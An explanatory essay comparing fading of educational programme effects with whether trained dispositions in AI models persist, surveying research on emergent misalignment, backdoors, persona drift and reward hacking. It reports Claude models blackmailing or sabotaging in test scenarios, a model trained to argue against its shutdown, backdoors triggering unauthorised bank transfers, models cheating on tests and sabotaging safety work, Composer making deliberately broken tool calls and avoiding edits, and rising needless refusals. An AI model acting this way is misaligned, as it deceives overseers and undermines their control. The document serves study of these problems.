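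A model can also show internal signs of misalignment that an ordinary test does not detect. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many components, and found one associated with the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the component was already more active, though the model scored 0% for misalignment. A score near zero after corrective training is therefore weak evidence that no trace of the earlier training remains.

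The quick repair resembles the erosion of the impermanence philosophy, although the repair reversed a harmful change and the erosion reversed one that was meant to be good. In both cases, later training on ordinary, acceptable answers moved the model back towards its behaviour before a fairly short treatment. Training that doesn't target a disposition has no built-in tendency to preserve good ones.

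Wang and colleagues do not claim that a little good training will remove every harmful disposition. They explain emergent misalignment by proposing that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that narrow training can make a bad one more prominent. GPT-4o had learned to be a well-behaved assistant long before it was trained on the insecure code, so the repair only had to bring that behaviour back. If a bad habit had been reinforced throughout a model's training, there might be no such earlier behaviour to bring back.

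Researchers had already seen lost behaviour return quickly in simpler models. In 2023 Jain and colleagues studied small networks on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning often seemed to remove an ability while leaving most of it in place. They described the change as a thin "wrapper" over the old ability. A few more training steps on a related task brought it back, much as people relearn a forgotten list faster than they first learned it.

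The same could happen to a disposition that a developer believed it had removed. Suppose a company repairs a misaligned model by training it on health advice, confirms that it answers questions politely, and later trains it on a large collection of code without checking the code for security flaws. The model still has some tendency to write insecure code, and the new examples would reinforce it. The malicious answers might then return after far fewer examples than first produced them, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

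## What makes a disposition survive further training?

Developers cannot always choose what a model learns after they shape its character. Anyone can download a model with public weights and fine-tune it, and a company's own next round of training may aim to improve the model's programming rather than its honesty. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train dispositions that survive later training. In 2026, OpenAI tried rewarding good behaviour in many realistic settings, and Anthropic tried teaching its models the reasons for good behaviour.

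### Rewarding good behaviour in many settings

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They built a set of conversations around 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one of 12 fields, such as medicine, law or engineering. A conversation meant to elicit caution, for example, might involve a patient coming off a drug or an engineer installing a risky update. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the response.

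The team then trained two copies of a model with RL, using the same amount of computing power for each. One copy's training data was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard RL data. The other copy, the baseline, received only standard data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the treated copy scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.41. The treated copy also did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of honesty, safety and health advice, and its average lead across all 53 was 9 percentage points.

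The effect depended on the reward. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it improved significantly on none of them. The effect also extended beyond the training topics. A model whose 5% contained only health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that measures whether a model cheats on impossible programming tasks.

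These results show that the disposition was broad. To test whether it could survive later training, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both the treated model and a comparison model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. Higher scores are better on every test, including the one for misalignment.

| Test | Fall in comparison model | Fall in treated model |
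|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

After the harmful training, the treated model got worse on HealthBench by almost as much as the comparison model did, so the earlier RL had not simply made it hard to train. But the harm spread much less to its other behaviour, and it largely avoided the emergent misalignment that the comparison model showed. Any lead the treated model had before the harmful training would have grown by 0.28 on the misalignment test and by 0.04 on HealthBench, rather than fading.

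However, the comparison model "had not undergone any RL", unlike the baseline from the main experiment, so the two models differed in all of their RL and not only in the 5% that rewarded good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might entrench a model's behaviour. Standard RL also repeatedly rewards a model for acting as a competent assistant, which could by itself make a malicious character harder to bring out.

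Giving the baseline the same harmful training could settle the question. If its misalignment score also fell by about 0.08, the special conversations would have added nothing to the model's resistance. If it fell by about 0.36, the conversations would account for nearly all of that resistance. In a separate test, the treated copy resisted hostile prompts better than the baseline did, but prompts don't change a model's weights.

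### Teaching the reasons

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models worked as agents and could protect themselves or their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways Anthropic tried to reduce this rate.

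The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system in a very similar situation did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new examples by instructing the model, for instance, to be transparent and respect rules, and deleted these instructions before training. The actions in the new examples were no better, but the responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice.

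| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Examples with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data in the last row looks nothing like the test. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval, and the model discusses the risks. The user has to make the decision, whereas in the test the model must act.

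To create this data, Claude rewrote each draft response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. So even advice on ethical dilemmas did little unless the responses were good. Rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

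De la Fuente and Conmy separated the two more cleanly in a very simple case. Using only mathematics problems, they trained a small model to put its final answers in a box, then asked it about other subjects. A model trained on examples alone boxed 10% of its answers. When every training example also contained a sentence stating the rule, the model boxed 95%.

The stated rule worked best, though part of its benefit may have had nothing to do with its meaning. A sentence that only described the question as one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 63%, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects.

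All these figures measure how widely a behaviour generalises immediately after training. To test whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model. The first had only ordinary SFT. The other three trained first on documents about the constitution, then had SFT on either the same ordinary data, examples of harmless conduct or answers about the model's values. All four then went through RL on tasks designed to make a model harmless.

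Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead. All the versions kept improving, so the early gains did not wear off in absolute terms. But a lead can shrink while both groups improve, as it did in Building Blocks, so this result doesn't show how much of the early advantage persisted.

The RL in this test also pushed in the same direction as the earlier training, so it was more like following one reading programme with another than sending children back to ordinary lessons. Commercial models get a lot of RL on programming and other work, which may reward quite different behaviour. Anthropic states that it did not test whether the improvements from a separate project on automated alignment research persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

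Anthropic's released models provide some indirect evidence. The company reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The improvement therefore lasted to the end of training. But Anthropic changed much else between these models, and there is no untreated copy for comparison. It had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

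### Boosters, longer programmes and foundations

For people, the most direct remedy for fading is a booster session, which repeats part of a programme some time after it ends. A therapist might see a patient again after six months, or a school might go back over last year's mathematics. Relearning takes less effort than learning, so a booster can be shorter than the original programme.

How much a booster can achieve depends on why the effect faded. In the mathematics programme that Kang and colleagues studied, about 40% of the effect remained after a year. Forgetting had removed about 15% of the original effect and catch-up by other pupils about 55%, while transfer from earlier to later learning had added back about 10%. A booster that restored everything the programme's pupils had forgotten, but taught them nothing new, would have raised the remaining share to about 55%. The rest of their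 lead would still be gone because the other pupils had learned the same material. This ceiling comes from one study's estimates, and a real booster might fall well short of it.

A frozen model doesn't need boosters, because its training doesn't fade between sessions. If further training weakens a disposition, the closest equivalent to a booster would be repeating the original examples. But that is also further training, and it might damage what the model has just learned. In the experiments with the philosophy of impermanence, Claude's examples taught the model the philosophy but made it worse at science questions. Later training on the model's own answers made it better at science questions but weakened the philosophy, so repeating Claude's examples might make it worse at science again.

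Mixing the two kinds of data avoided this problem. This is more like a school returning to old topics in new lessons than like a booster, because mixed-in examples can correct each small loss as training proceeds, while a booster repairs a loss that has already happened. A developer can also replay the same examples in any proportion without the model getting bored or outgrowing them.

Neither method would preserve the treated model's lead if the untreated copy learned the same behaviour from later training. Both also depend on the cooperation of whoever does the later training, and someone who downloads a model to make it give bad medical advice has no reason to mix in OpenAI's conversations about truthfulness. A disposition that resisted such training by itself would be more useful here than any form of repetition.

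Another remedy for fading effects in people is a longer or more intensive programme. In trials with children, Watts and colleagues found that programme length and the other features they examined were poor predictors of which effects would last. The equivalent for a model is more training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that larger sets of examples reduced misaligned actions further, and that blackmail kept declining as they increased the documents about the constitution to 350 million tokens. However, they measured these effects soon after the training, and Ji and colleagues found a faster decline in models with more alignment training, so these gains may not last.

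A programme's effects might also last longer if it teaches something that later learning builds on, as early reading helps a child learn from books. RL could give a disposition a similar advantage, because it can only reward responses that the model produces. Suppose one model gives a careful, honest answer to a hard question in half of its attempts, and another does so in one of twenty. If RL rewards such answers, the first model initially receives ten times as many rewards and so has more chances to learn from them. Its lead might grow at first, though the second model could catch up later.

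This would fit Kutasov and colleagues' view that early training on the constitution and later RL reinforce each other, but they did not test the mechanism. The mechanism would help a disposition survive only if RL rewards that disposition. A model that is honest when RL begins earns no extra reward for its honesty if the tasks reward only working code, and may earn less if they reward claiming that broken code works.

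### Does durability favour good dispositions?

The same head start could strengthen a bad habit. If the scoring program doesn't detect cheating, a model that already cheats on some programming tasks will collect more rewards for it than a model that rarely tries. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on such tasks.

Teaching reasons can also strengthen bad dispositions. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to argue against being shut down or replaced, using three versions of the training data. In one version, the responses mostly gave ordinary practical reasons for keeping the model running. Another used a larger model's original responses, and in the third, the larger model had rewritten those responses to explain why the model's continued existence mattered.

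In 36 simulated scenarios, the model trained on the rewritten responses defended itself most strongly. In one, it worked at a university help desk during a change of account system. A user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that it stay available because of what it had learned about the users' problems. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether this trait would survive later training, but the experiment shows that explicit reasons can make an unwanted trait stronger and more general, as they can with a good one.

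The best-known evidence that bad behaviour can outlast attempts to remove it comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They deliberately gave models backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. Some of these behaviours survived SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. According to the summary of these results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

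A backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, can survive safety training more easily than one the model shows openly. If the trigger never appears during that training, the model never gives the bad response, so there is nothing to penalise. The behaviour can still disappear by accident, because training on other inputs changes the weights it depends on.

Later work suggests that such accidents are common. Researchers have found that many models deliberately trained to misbehave, including some modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*, stop misbehaving after unrelated training, such as learning to talk like a pirate. Planted behaviours are therefore not always as durable as those Hubinger and colleagues studied.

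Huang and colleagues studied how backdoors disappear in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, when it is used as an agent with tools. In one case, an internet address from a certain range triggered an unauthorised bank transfer. Acting as a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, the team planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared.

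Planting a second backdoor in a model erased the first in somewhat more than half of 115 experiments. In the others, the first survived at least partly, or its trigger started to set off the second backdoor's action. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all of the first backdoors that remained. Backdoors were harder to erase when the model had several. When two to four had been planted together, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them.

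Even successful removal did not always restore the model to its earlier state. One repaired model no longer acted on the original trigger, but its internal activity still contained traces of it. The result may also depend on the unusual defence, because planting and removing a backdoor differs a good deal from ordinary safety training.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to last. Huang and colleagues describe research by Cui and colleagues (2026) on planting a backdoor whose gradients align with those of ordinary tasks. Training the model on harmless tasks could then strengthen the hidden behaviour.

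Good dispositions have some practical advantages. Developers look for bad behaviour and train against what they find, and much of the text used in later training consists of acceptable answers. But these advantages come from the developers' choices, so they don't protect a good disposition from someone who trains the model to do harm, and they don't remove a bad one that nobody has noticed.

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's experiment, suggest that a model may learn many characters in pretraining, that a little SFT may draw one out only shallowly, and that RL may fix it more firmly. They warn that RL could also lock in undesirable characters. Their treated model refused 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. If RL makes that extra caution as durable as the honesty, developers may later find it hard to train away needless refusals.

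## Does an unsupportive environment have a counterpart for a model?

A developer can try to train a disposition that lasts in any environment. Many researchers in early education focus instead on the later environment, arguing that weak primary schools fail to build on the start that a good preschool gives children. This explanation might apply even to a frozen model, which cannot forget its training but is in a new environment each time someone uses it.

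### Do better schools preserve early gains?

In *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions*, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017) call this the sustaining-environments perspective. On this view, early gains last only if later surroundings are good enough to keep children developing at a normal rate. In other theories, the quality of the later school matters less. If skills build on one another, for instance, a child with the right early skills can benefit from almost any classroom.

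The contrast between Perry Preschool and another American programme, the Abecedarian Project, seems to support the idea. Perry's effect on IQ was 0.75 SD at age five but had almost vanished by age eight. Abecedarian ran from birth to age five, and its effects on IQ lasted well beyond that age. Perry's children went on to low-quality schools in Ypsilanti, while Abecedarian's went to relatively good ones in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. But Abecedarian also enrolled children much younger and took place a decade later, so the schools are only one possible reason for the difference.

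According to Bailey, Watts and Hart, the strongest evidence for the idea came from Johnson and Jackson, who found in 2019 that the effects of Head Start lasted better among pupils who later attended better-funded schools. Carneiro and colleagues found no such pattern in an experiment that randomly assigned pupils to classrooms throughout elementary school. The benefits of an effective teacher faded just as much whether or not pupils had a more effective teacher the following year. A meta-analysis by Bailey, Watts, Hart and others also found that early effects were no more likely to last when better learning environments followed.

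Jenkins and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the national evaluation of Head Start and in the Building Blocks trial. They tried many measures of teaching quality in kindergarten and first grade, but none predicted which effects would last. However, the children weren't randomly assigned to their later classrooms, so differences between families could have hidden a real benefit.

An experiment can avoid this problem by providing the later support itself. It then needs four groups, with and without the programme and with and without the support, to work out

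benefit of support for persistence = programme's effect with later support − programme's effect without it

Building Blocks had only three of these groups. In some schools that had used the preschool curriculum, kindergarten and first-grade teachers received training in how to build on it. Their pupils did somewhat better in mathematics at the end of first grade, though the evidence was weak. No group had the trained teachers without the preschool curriculum, so researchers cannot tell whether the teachers preserved the programme's effect or would have helped any child.

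Abecedarian's researchers also gave half of the treated children, chosen at random, three years of extra help at home and at school, including summer camps. The help had no effect on IQ, and a modest gain in mathematics at age eight soon disappeared. Gains in reading may have lasted longer, but the study was too small to tell.

### Why a good school can speed fade-out

A better school can raise every child's results and still make a programme's effect fade faster. In the invented example below, teachers at the good school give most of their attention to children who are behind.

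| | Untreated children | Treated children | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of preschool | 50 points | 60 points | 10 points |
| After a year at an ordinary school | 62 points | 69 points | 7 points |
| After a year at a good school | 75 points | 78 points | 3 points |

Both groups do better at the good school, but only 30% of the effect persists there, compared with 70% at the ordinary school. Bailey, Watts and Hart think this may happen in practice, because what kindergarten teachers regard as good teaching probably helps the least prepared children most. A high persistence rate is therefore not always good. They point out that researchers could make effects last by sending untreated children to worse schools, which would be unethical.

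Another result from Building Blocks weakens the case that the fade-out happened because later lessons were too easy. Some untreated children had reached the same level as treated ones by the end of preschool. Lessons that were too easy for children at that level should have held both groups back equally. But the untreated children learned more than the treated ones over the next year, and the difference was almost as large as the fade-out in that period. Presumably the untreated children had got ahead because of something lasting in themselves or their homes, which the programme had not given to the treated children.

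### When ability shapes surroundings

Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, propose that people's abilities help determine their surroundings. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays basketball a little better, so enjoys it more and practises more. The child may then get into the school team and receive professional coaching. Similarly, a child who does slightly better at school may earn praise, spend more time in the library and move into a higher stream.

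Schools sort children by how well they do. Bailey and colleagues report that in Abecedarian, 30% of treated children and 49% of untreated children received special education at some point up to ninth grade. The programme also reduced the share who repeated a grade from 58% to 34%.

An advantage that starts this way can also be lost. Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, imagines a child whose neighbour is a basketball fanatic. The neighbour's enthusiasm gives the child a small advantage, which practice and coaching then multiply. If the neighbour moves away, the cycle tends to reverse. Genes have more influence over a lifetime partly because they stay the same.

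Dickens (2008), in *What is g?*, a talk with the same title, gives the theory as two equations:

Mₜ = aG + bEₜ

Eₜ = cMₜ₋₁ + eₜ

M is measured ability, G is genetic endowment and E is the quality of the person's environment. The subscript t marks the period, for example a school year. In the second equation, this year's environment depends on last year's ability and on e, which stands for outside influences such as a preschool programme. The constants a, b and c set the strength of each link.

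In a randomised trial, both groups have the same genetic endowment on average, so G drops out of the comparison. Putting one equation into the other gives the treated group's lead:

lead this year = (b × c) × lead last year + direct benefit of this year's programme

Suppose b × c is 0.5 and the programme directly adds 6 IQ points each year it runs. The table compares a programme that stops after two years with one that never stops.

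| Year | Lead, programme stops after year 2 | Lead, programme continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 4.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 2.3 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 11.6 points |

While the programme runs, the children's progress brings them better surroundings, which add to the programme's direct benefit, and their lead approaches 12 points. Once the programme stops, the lead halves each year. The children still have better surroundings than they otherwise would, but not good enough to keep them at their new level.

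Protzko (2015) objects that models in which ability and environment fully reinforce each other do not fit the evidence of fade-out. If a higher IQ brought better surroundings, one might expect those surroundings to keep it high. In the equations, whether they do depends on the strength of the loop. At b × c = 1, a lead would never shrink, and above 1 it would grow without limit. Dickens argues that the model has to be stable to fit the facts, and that advantages nobody maintains, such as those from preschool, will then tend to fade. Protzko's objection therefore applies only to a strong loop.

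The equations also predict that a lead shrinks by the same fraction each year. Bailey and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 67 studies of early education, where the average effect on cognitive skills fell from 0.23 SD to 0.10 SD within a year and then halved again over the next year or two. But catch-up could produce a similar curve, and in the larger set of trials that Watts and colleagues analysed, the average effect levelled off above zero. The equations may overstate the loss because in them ability doesn't persist on its own, so a child who has learned to read keeps the skill only as long as the surroundings support it.

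On this theory, a programme's effects could last longer if it changed what children seek out. If it left them keen to find demanding books and friends, c would rise. With b × c at 0.8 instead of 0.5, a child who would otherwise have been average would keep 4.6 of the 9 points three years after the programme ended, instead of 1.1.

### What does a model choose for itself?

For a chatbot, c is close to zero from one conversation to the next because it answers whoever writes to it, and an honest reply to one user doesn't make the next user more likely to be honest. People do choose between chatbots, so one that corrects mistakes bluntly may lose users who dislike that, which changes the mix of uses but not the model.

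Within a conversation, c can be larger because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. An agent builds more of its own context, since it decides which files to open, which searches to run and which results to check. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program. A careful agent runs the tests, which add an accurate list of what is broken to its context. A careless one writes that the problem is probably solved and bases its next ten steps on that claim. A slight difference in care at the start could grow over a long task, much as a slight difference in height can lead to a large difference in basketball skill.

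These two agents' contexts differ only until the task ends, unless the software saves notes for later sessions. If the careless agent starts again with an empty context, it is exactly as careless as it was when it first started.

### Drift in long conversations

A model's behaviour can also change over a conversation even when nobody is trying to change it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this in three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its average activations while it was in character. They then subtracted the average over these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how closely any reply resembled the model's usual helpful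 character.

Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with programming or writing, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of three other models played the user.

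Lu and colleagues found that a reply's position depended mostly on the message just before it, even though this drift looks like a disposition wearing off. The content of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message had pushed the model a little further from wherever it already was, the message would probably have predicted the movement better.

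The test cannot fully separate the two possibilities, because users write each message in response to what came before. A message about grief usually comes in a conversation about grief, so it also carries information about the earlier turns. But if Lu and colleagues are right, a user who switched from talking about loneliness to asking for a spreadsheet formula would probably get the usual assistant back at once.

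The feedback is more direct when a model talks to itself, because its own words determine the next message. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of such a conversation. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how long a current one would stay in character. Baltaji and colleagues found that telling several agents to debate made their characters less stable, although one might expect debate to make each agent stick to its role.

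Drift can make a model less safe. When Lu and colleagues made a harmful request after one reply, models that had moved further from the assistant character were more likely to comply. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), partly because compliance also depended on which character the model had adopted. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both characters were about equally far from the assistant.

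Lu and colleagues also tested a way of holding a model in place during use, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The cap works somewhat like a sustaining environment, since it supports the trained character without further training and its effect ends when it is removed.

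### Bad instructions at the start

Lu and colleagues studied only models that had the usual training, so their results don't show whether the difference between a treated and an untreated model shrinks in difficult surroundings. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the model they had trained on beneficial traits with the baseline that had received only standard RL. They told both models to play a character, then scored their answers on five tests of health and mental-health advice, where higher scores are better.

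| Character in the context | Baseline | Trait-trained model | Effect of trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| Adviser who breaks mental-health rules | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |

With the harmful medical character, the baseline lost 64% of its score and the trait-trained model lost 26%, so the effect of the training was about three times as large as without a character. With the other harmful character, it was about four times as large. The harmful characters therefore increased the effect, whereas the sustaining-environments perspective would predict a smaller effect in an unsupportive environment. The result is closer to Bailey, Watts and Hart's suggestion that effects may last longer in poor schools, where untreated children do worse.

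The size of this increase is uncertain. For the harmful medical character, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.132 less than the baseline's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.052 to 0.212. Some of its resistance may have come from refusing to play the part. On a wider set of alignment tests, it refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But the careful character improved both models' scores by about the same amount, which shows that the trait-trained model had not become generally unresponsive to instructions.

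In this case, the unsupportive environment was a few sentences of text, and removing them would return both models to their original scores. Leaving a bad school after five years would not return a child to their earlier state in the same way.

### Context and training on one scale

Berczi, Kim and colleagues propose that context and training push a model towards a character in the same way, and that the pushes add up:

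log-odds of a character = starting level + push from fine-tuning + push from context

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability that makes evidence easy to add. Suppose a model's log-odds of adopting some unpleasant character start at −4, a probability of about 2%. Either context or fine-tuning could add 3, raising the log-odds to −1 and the probability to about 27%, and a user could not tell which had happened. When the context is empty again, the model changed by context returns to 2%, but the fine-tuned one stays at 27%.

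Berczi and colleagues tested whether context alone could change a model's character by giving Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about a notorious historical figure. The model began to answer as that person, and its average score for good conduct on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from about 91 to 74. Lists of facts about cities, dishes or birds had essentially no such effect, perhaps because they don't point to any character the model learned in pretraining.

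The team then reversed the roles of context and training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about the same figure and filled its context with examples of ordinary assistant answers. These examples recovered 68% of the loss in good conduct after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

These results are early, and another language model scored the answers. The formula is a hypothesis that fits the results reasonably well. It also explains why the two kinds of environment are easy to confuse, because they can produce the same behaviour on a given day and the difference appears only when the context changes.

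### Learning to cheat

In RL, an environment is a set of tasks and a program that scores the model's attempts. If the scoring has a weakness, a model can earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program's tests report success without repairing the program. Training then makes such responses more likely, much as a teacher who never notices copying gives pupils a reason to copy.

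MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when its training rewards cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the team first trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then used RL to train them on tasks where they could cheat. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety work.

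This timing suggests that the models had learned something broader than a trick for earning points. A pupil who copies homework may come to see all rules as obstacles, and the models' behaviour changed in a similarly general way. But the team had taught the models about cheating beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens after a model starts to cheat than of how often a model would discover cheating by itself.

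The most direct remedy is to fix the scoring so that cheating no longer raises the score. But developers may not find every weakness, so researchers have also looked for ways to limit what a model learns from cheating. One is inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues described in 2025. During training, the developer's instructions explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. The trained model is then less likely to show that behaviour without those instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method also reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed from reward hacking.

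Asking a model to cheat during training can make it more trustworthy, probably because the request already accounts for the cheating. The model can follow the request without becoming more dishonest in general, so training is less likely to change its character. In Berczi and colleagues' formula, the context supplies a push that the weights would otherwise have had to supply. The effect of a context normally ends when the context does, but a context present during training can influence what the model keeps.

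Good training environments can also affect behaviour beyond their own tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded one model for beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health. On the test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, where higher scores mean less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline, though this was still well short of a perfect score.

### Which one resembles a poor school?

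The training environment is the closer counterpart to a poor school or bad friends, which change people mainly through what they learn and take with them. A teenager who spends years among thieves may go on stealing after moving to another town, and a model that earned rewards by cheating can go on cheating for users who have no reason to want it. A new conversation would not correct the habit, but further training might, as it did for the models that Wang and colleagues retrained.

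A bad context is more like a single evening in bad company than a long-term unsupportive environment. It can make a model's behaviour much worse while it lasts, and the harm to a user may be permanent, but it doesn't change a frozen model's weights. An agent that saves notes is a partial exception, because its notes from one session can become part of the context for the next.

An untreated copy might catch up with a treated one if later training rewards honesty, but both would then be honest. Later training that rewards cheating is more dangerous because it can give either copy a habit that outlasts the training.

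When a model behaves badly, a developer can find out which kind of environment is responsible by giving the same weights the same request in a fresh context. If the behaviour disappears, something in the old context caused it, and better instructions or shorter sessions may be enough to fix it. If the behaviour remains, the developer has to look at what the model's training rewarded.

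## What changes when deployed models keep learning or are replaced?

Most chatbots run on fixed weights between releases, as the argument from frozen weights assumes. But at least one developer now trains its models on everyday use and releases new weights within hours. Many products also save notes between sessions, so a new session doesn't start with an empty context. Developers also replace models whose weights never change, sometimes with a new version under the same name.

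### Training on everyday use

The company Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI that fits Wilf-Townsend's exception, a coding tool whose developer updates it several times a day. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next change. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other providers release a new model only every few months. GitHub, for example, has improved a similar model through a series of major updates.

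In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. Each round has four steps:

1. Users work with the current version.
2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor uses these rewards to adjust the weights.
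4. It tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

The weights of each version stay fixed while it is in use, so Composer doesn't learn during a conversation. But over a month, one person could use more than a hundred versions.

A simplified reward from Jain shows how this training can change a disposition. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, then

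expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This kind of training can let an untreated model catch up with a treated one. If Cursor had taught one copy of Tab in advance to hold back suggestions when unsure, an untreated copy would have learned much the same from users' rejections.

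Users' reactions can also teach a model bad habits. At one point, Composer started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed Composer making fewer edits and changed the reward. In another case, Cursor was leaving invalid tool calls (such as failed attempts to read a file or run a command) out of the training data, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

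In both cases, the model's behaviour affected what it learned next, as in Dickens and Flynn's theory, where a child who plays basketball well gets more coaching. When Composer asked a question, it avoided the feedback that might have improved its editing. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, so each attempt to cheat shows Cursor a flaw in the reward. That works if somebody notices the attempt and users dislike the behaviour.

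### Small losses over many updates

Frequent training also makes interference possible again, because each update changes weights that earlier dispositions depend on. Continual learning is the study of how models can keep learning without losing what they learned before. In 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy got encouraging results by mixing a model's own answers into its training, and OpenAI got them by rewarding good traits.

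These experiments followed a model through one or two rounds of later training. If Composer were updated every five hours, it would receive about 1,750 updates in a year. If each update preserved 99.9% of a disposition's effect and the losses compounded, 17% of the effect would remain after a year. At 99.99% per update, 84% would remain. These rates are invented, and real losses might cancel out or stop, but no ordinary test could detect a loss of 0.1% in a single update.

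Cursor's safeguard is to test each new version before release. The only test that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, the company's own programming benchmark, which would probably not detect a gradual loss of honesty. A developer could guard against such a loss by comparing each new version with a saved copy from a year earlier, as well as with the version it replaces. Losses too small to detect between successive versions might add up to a detectable one over the year.

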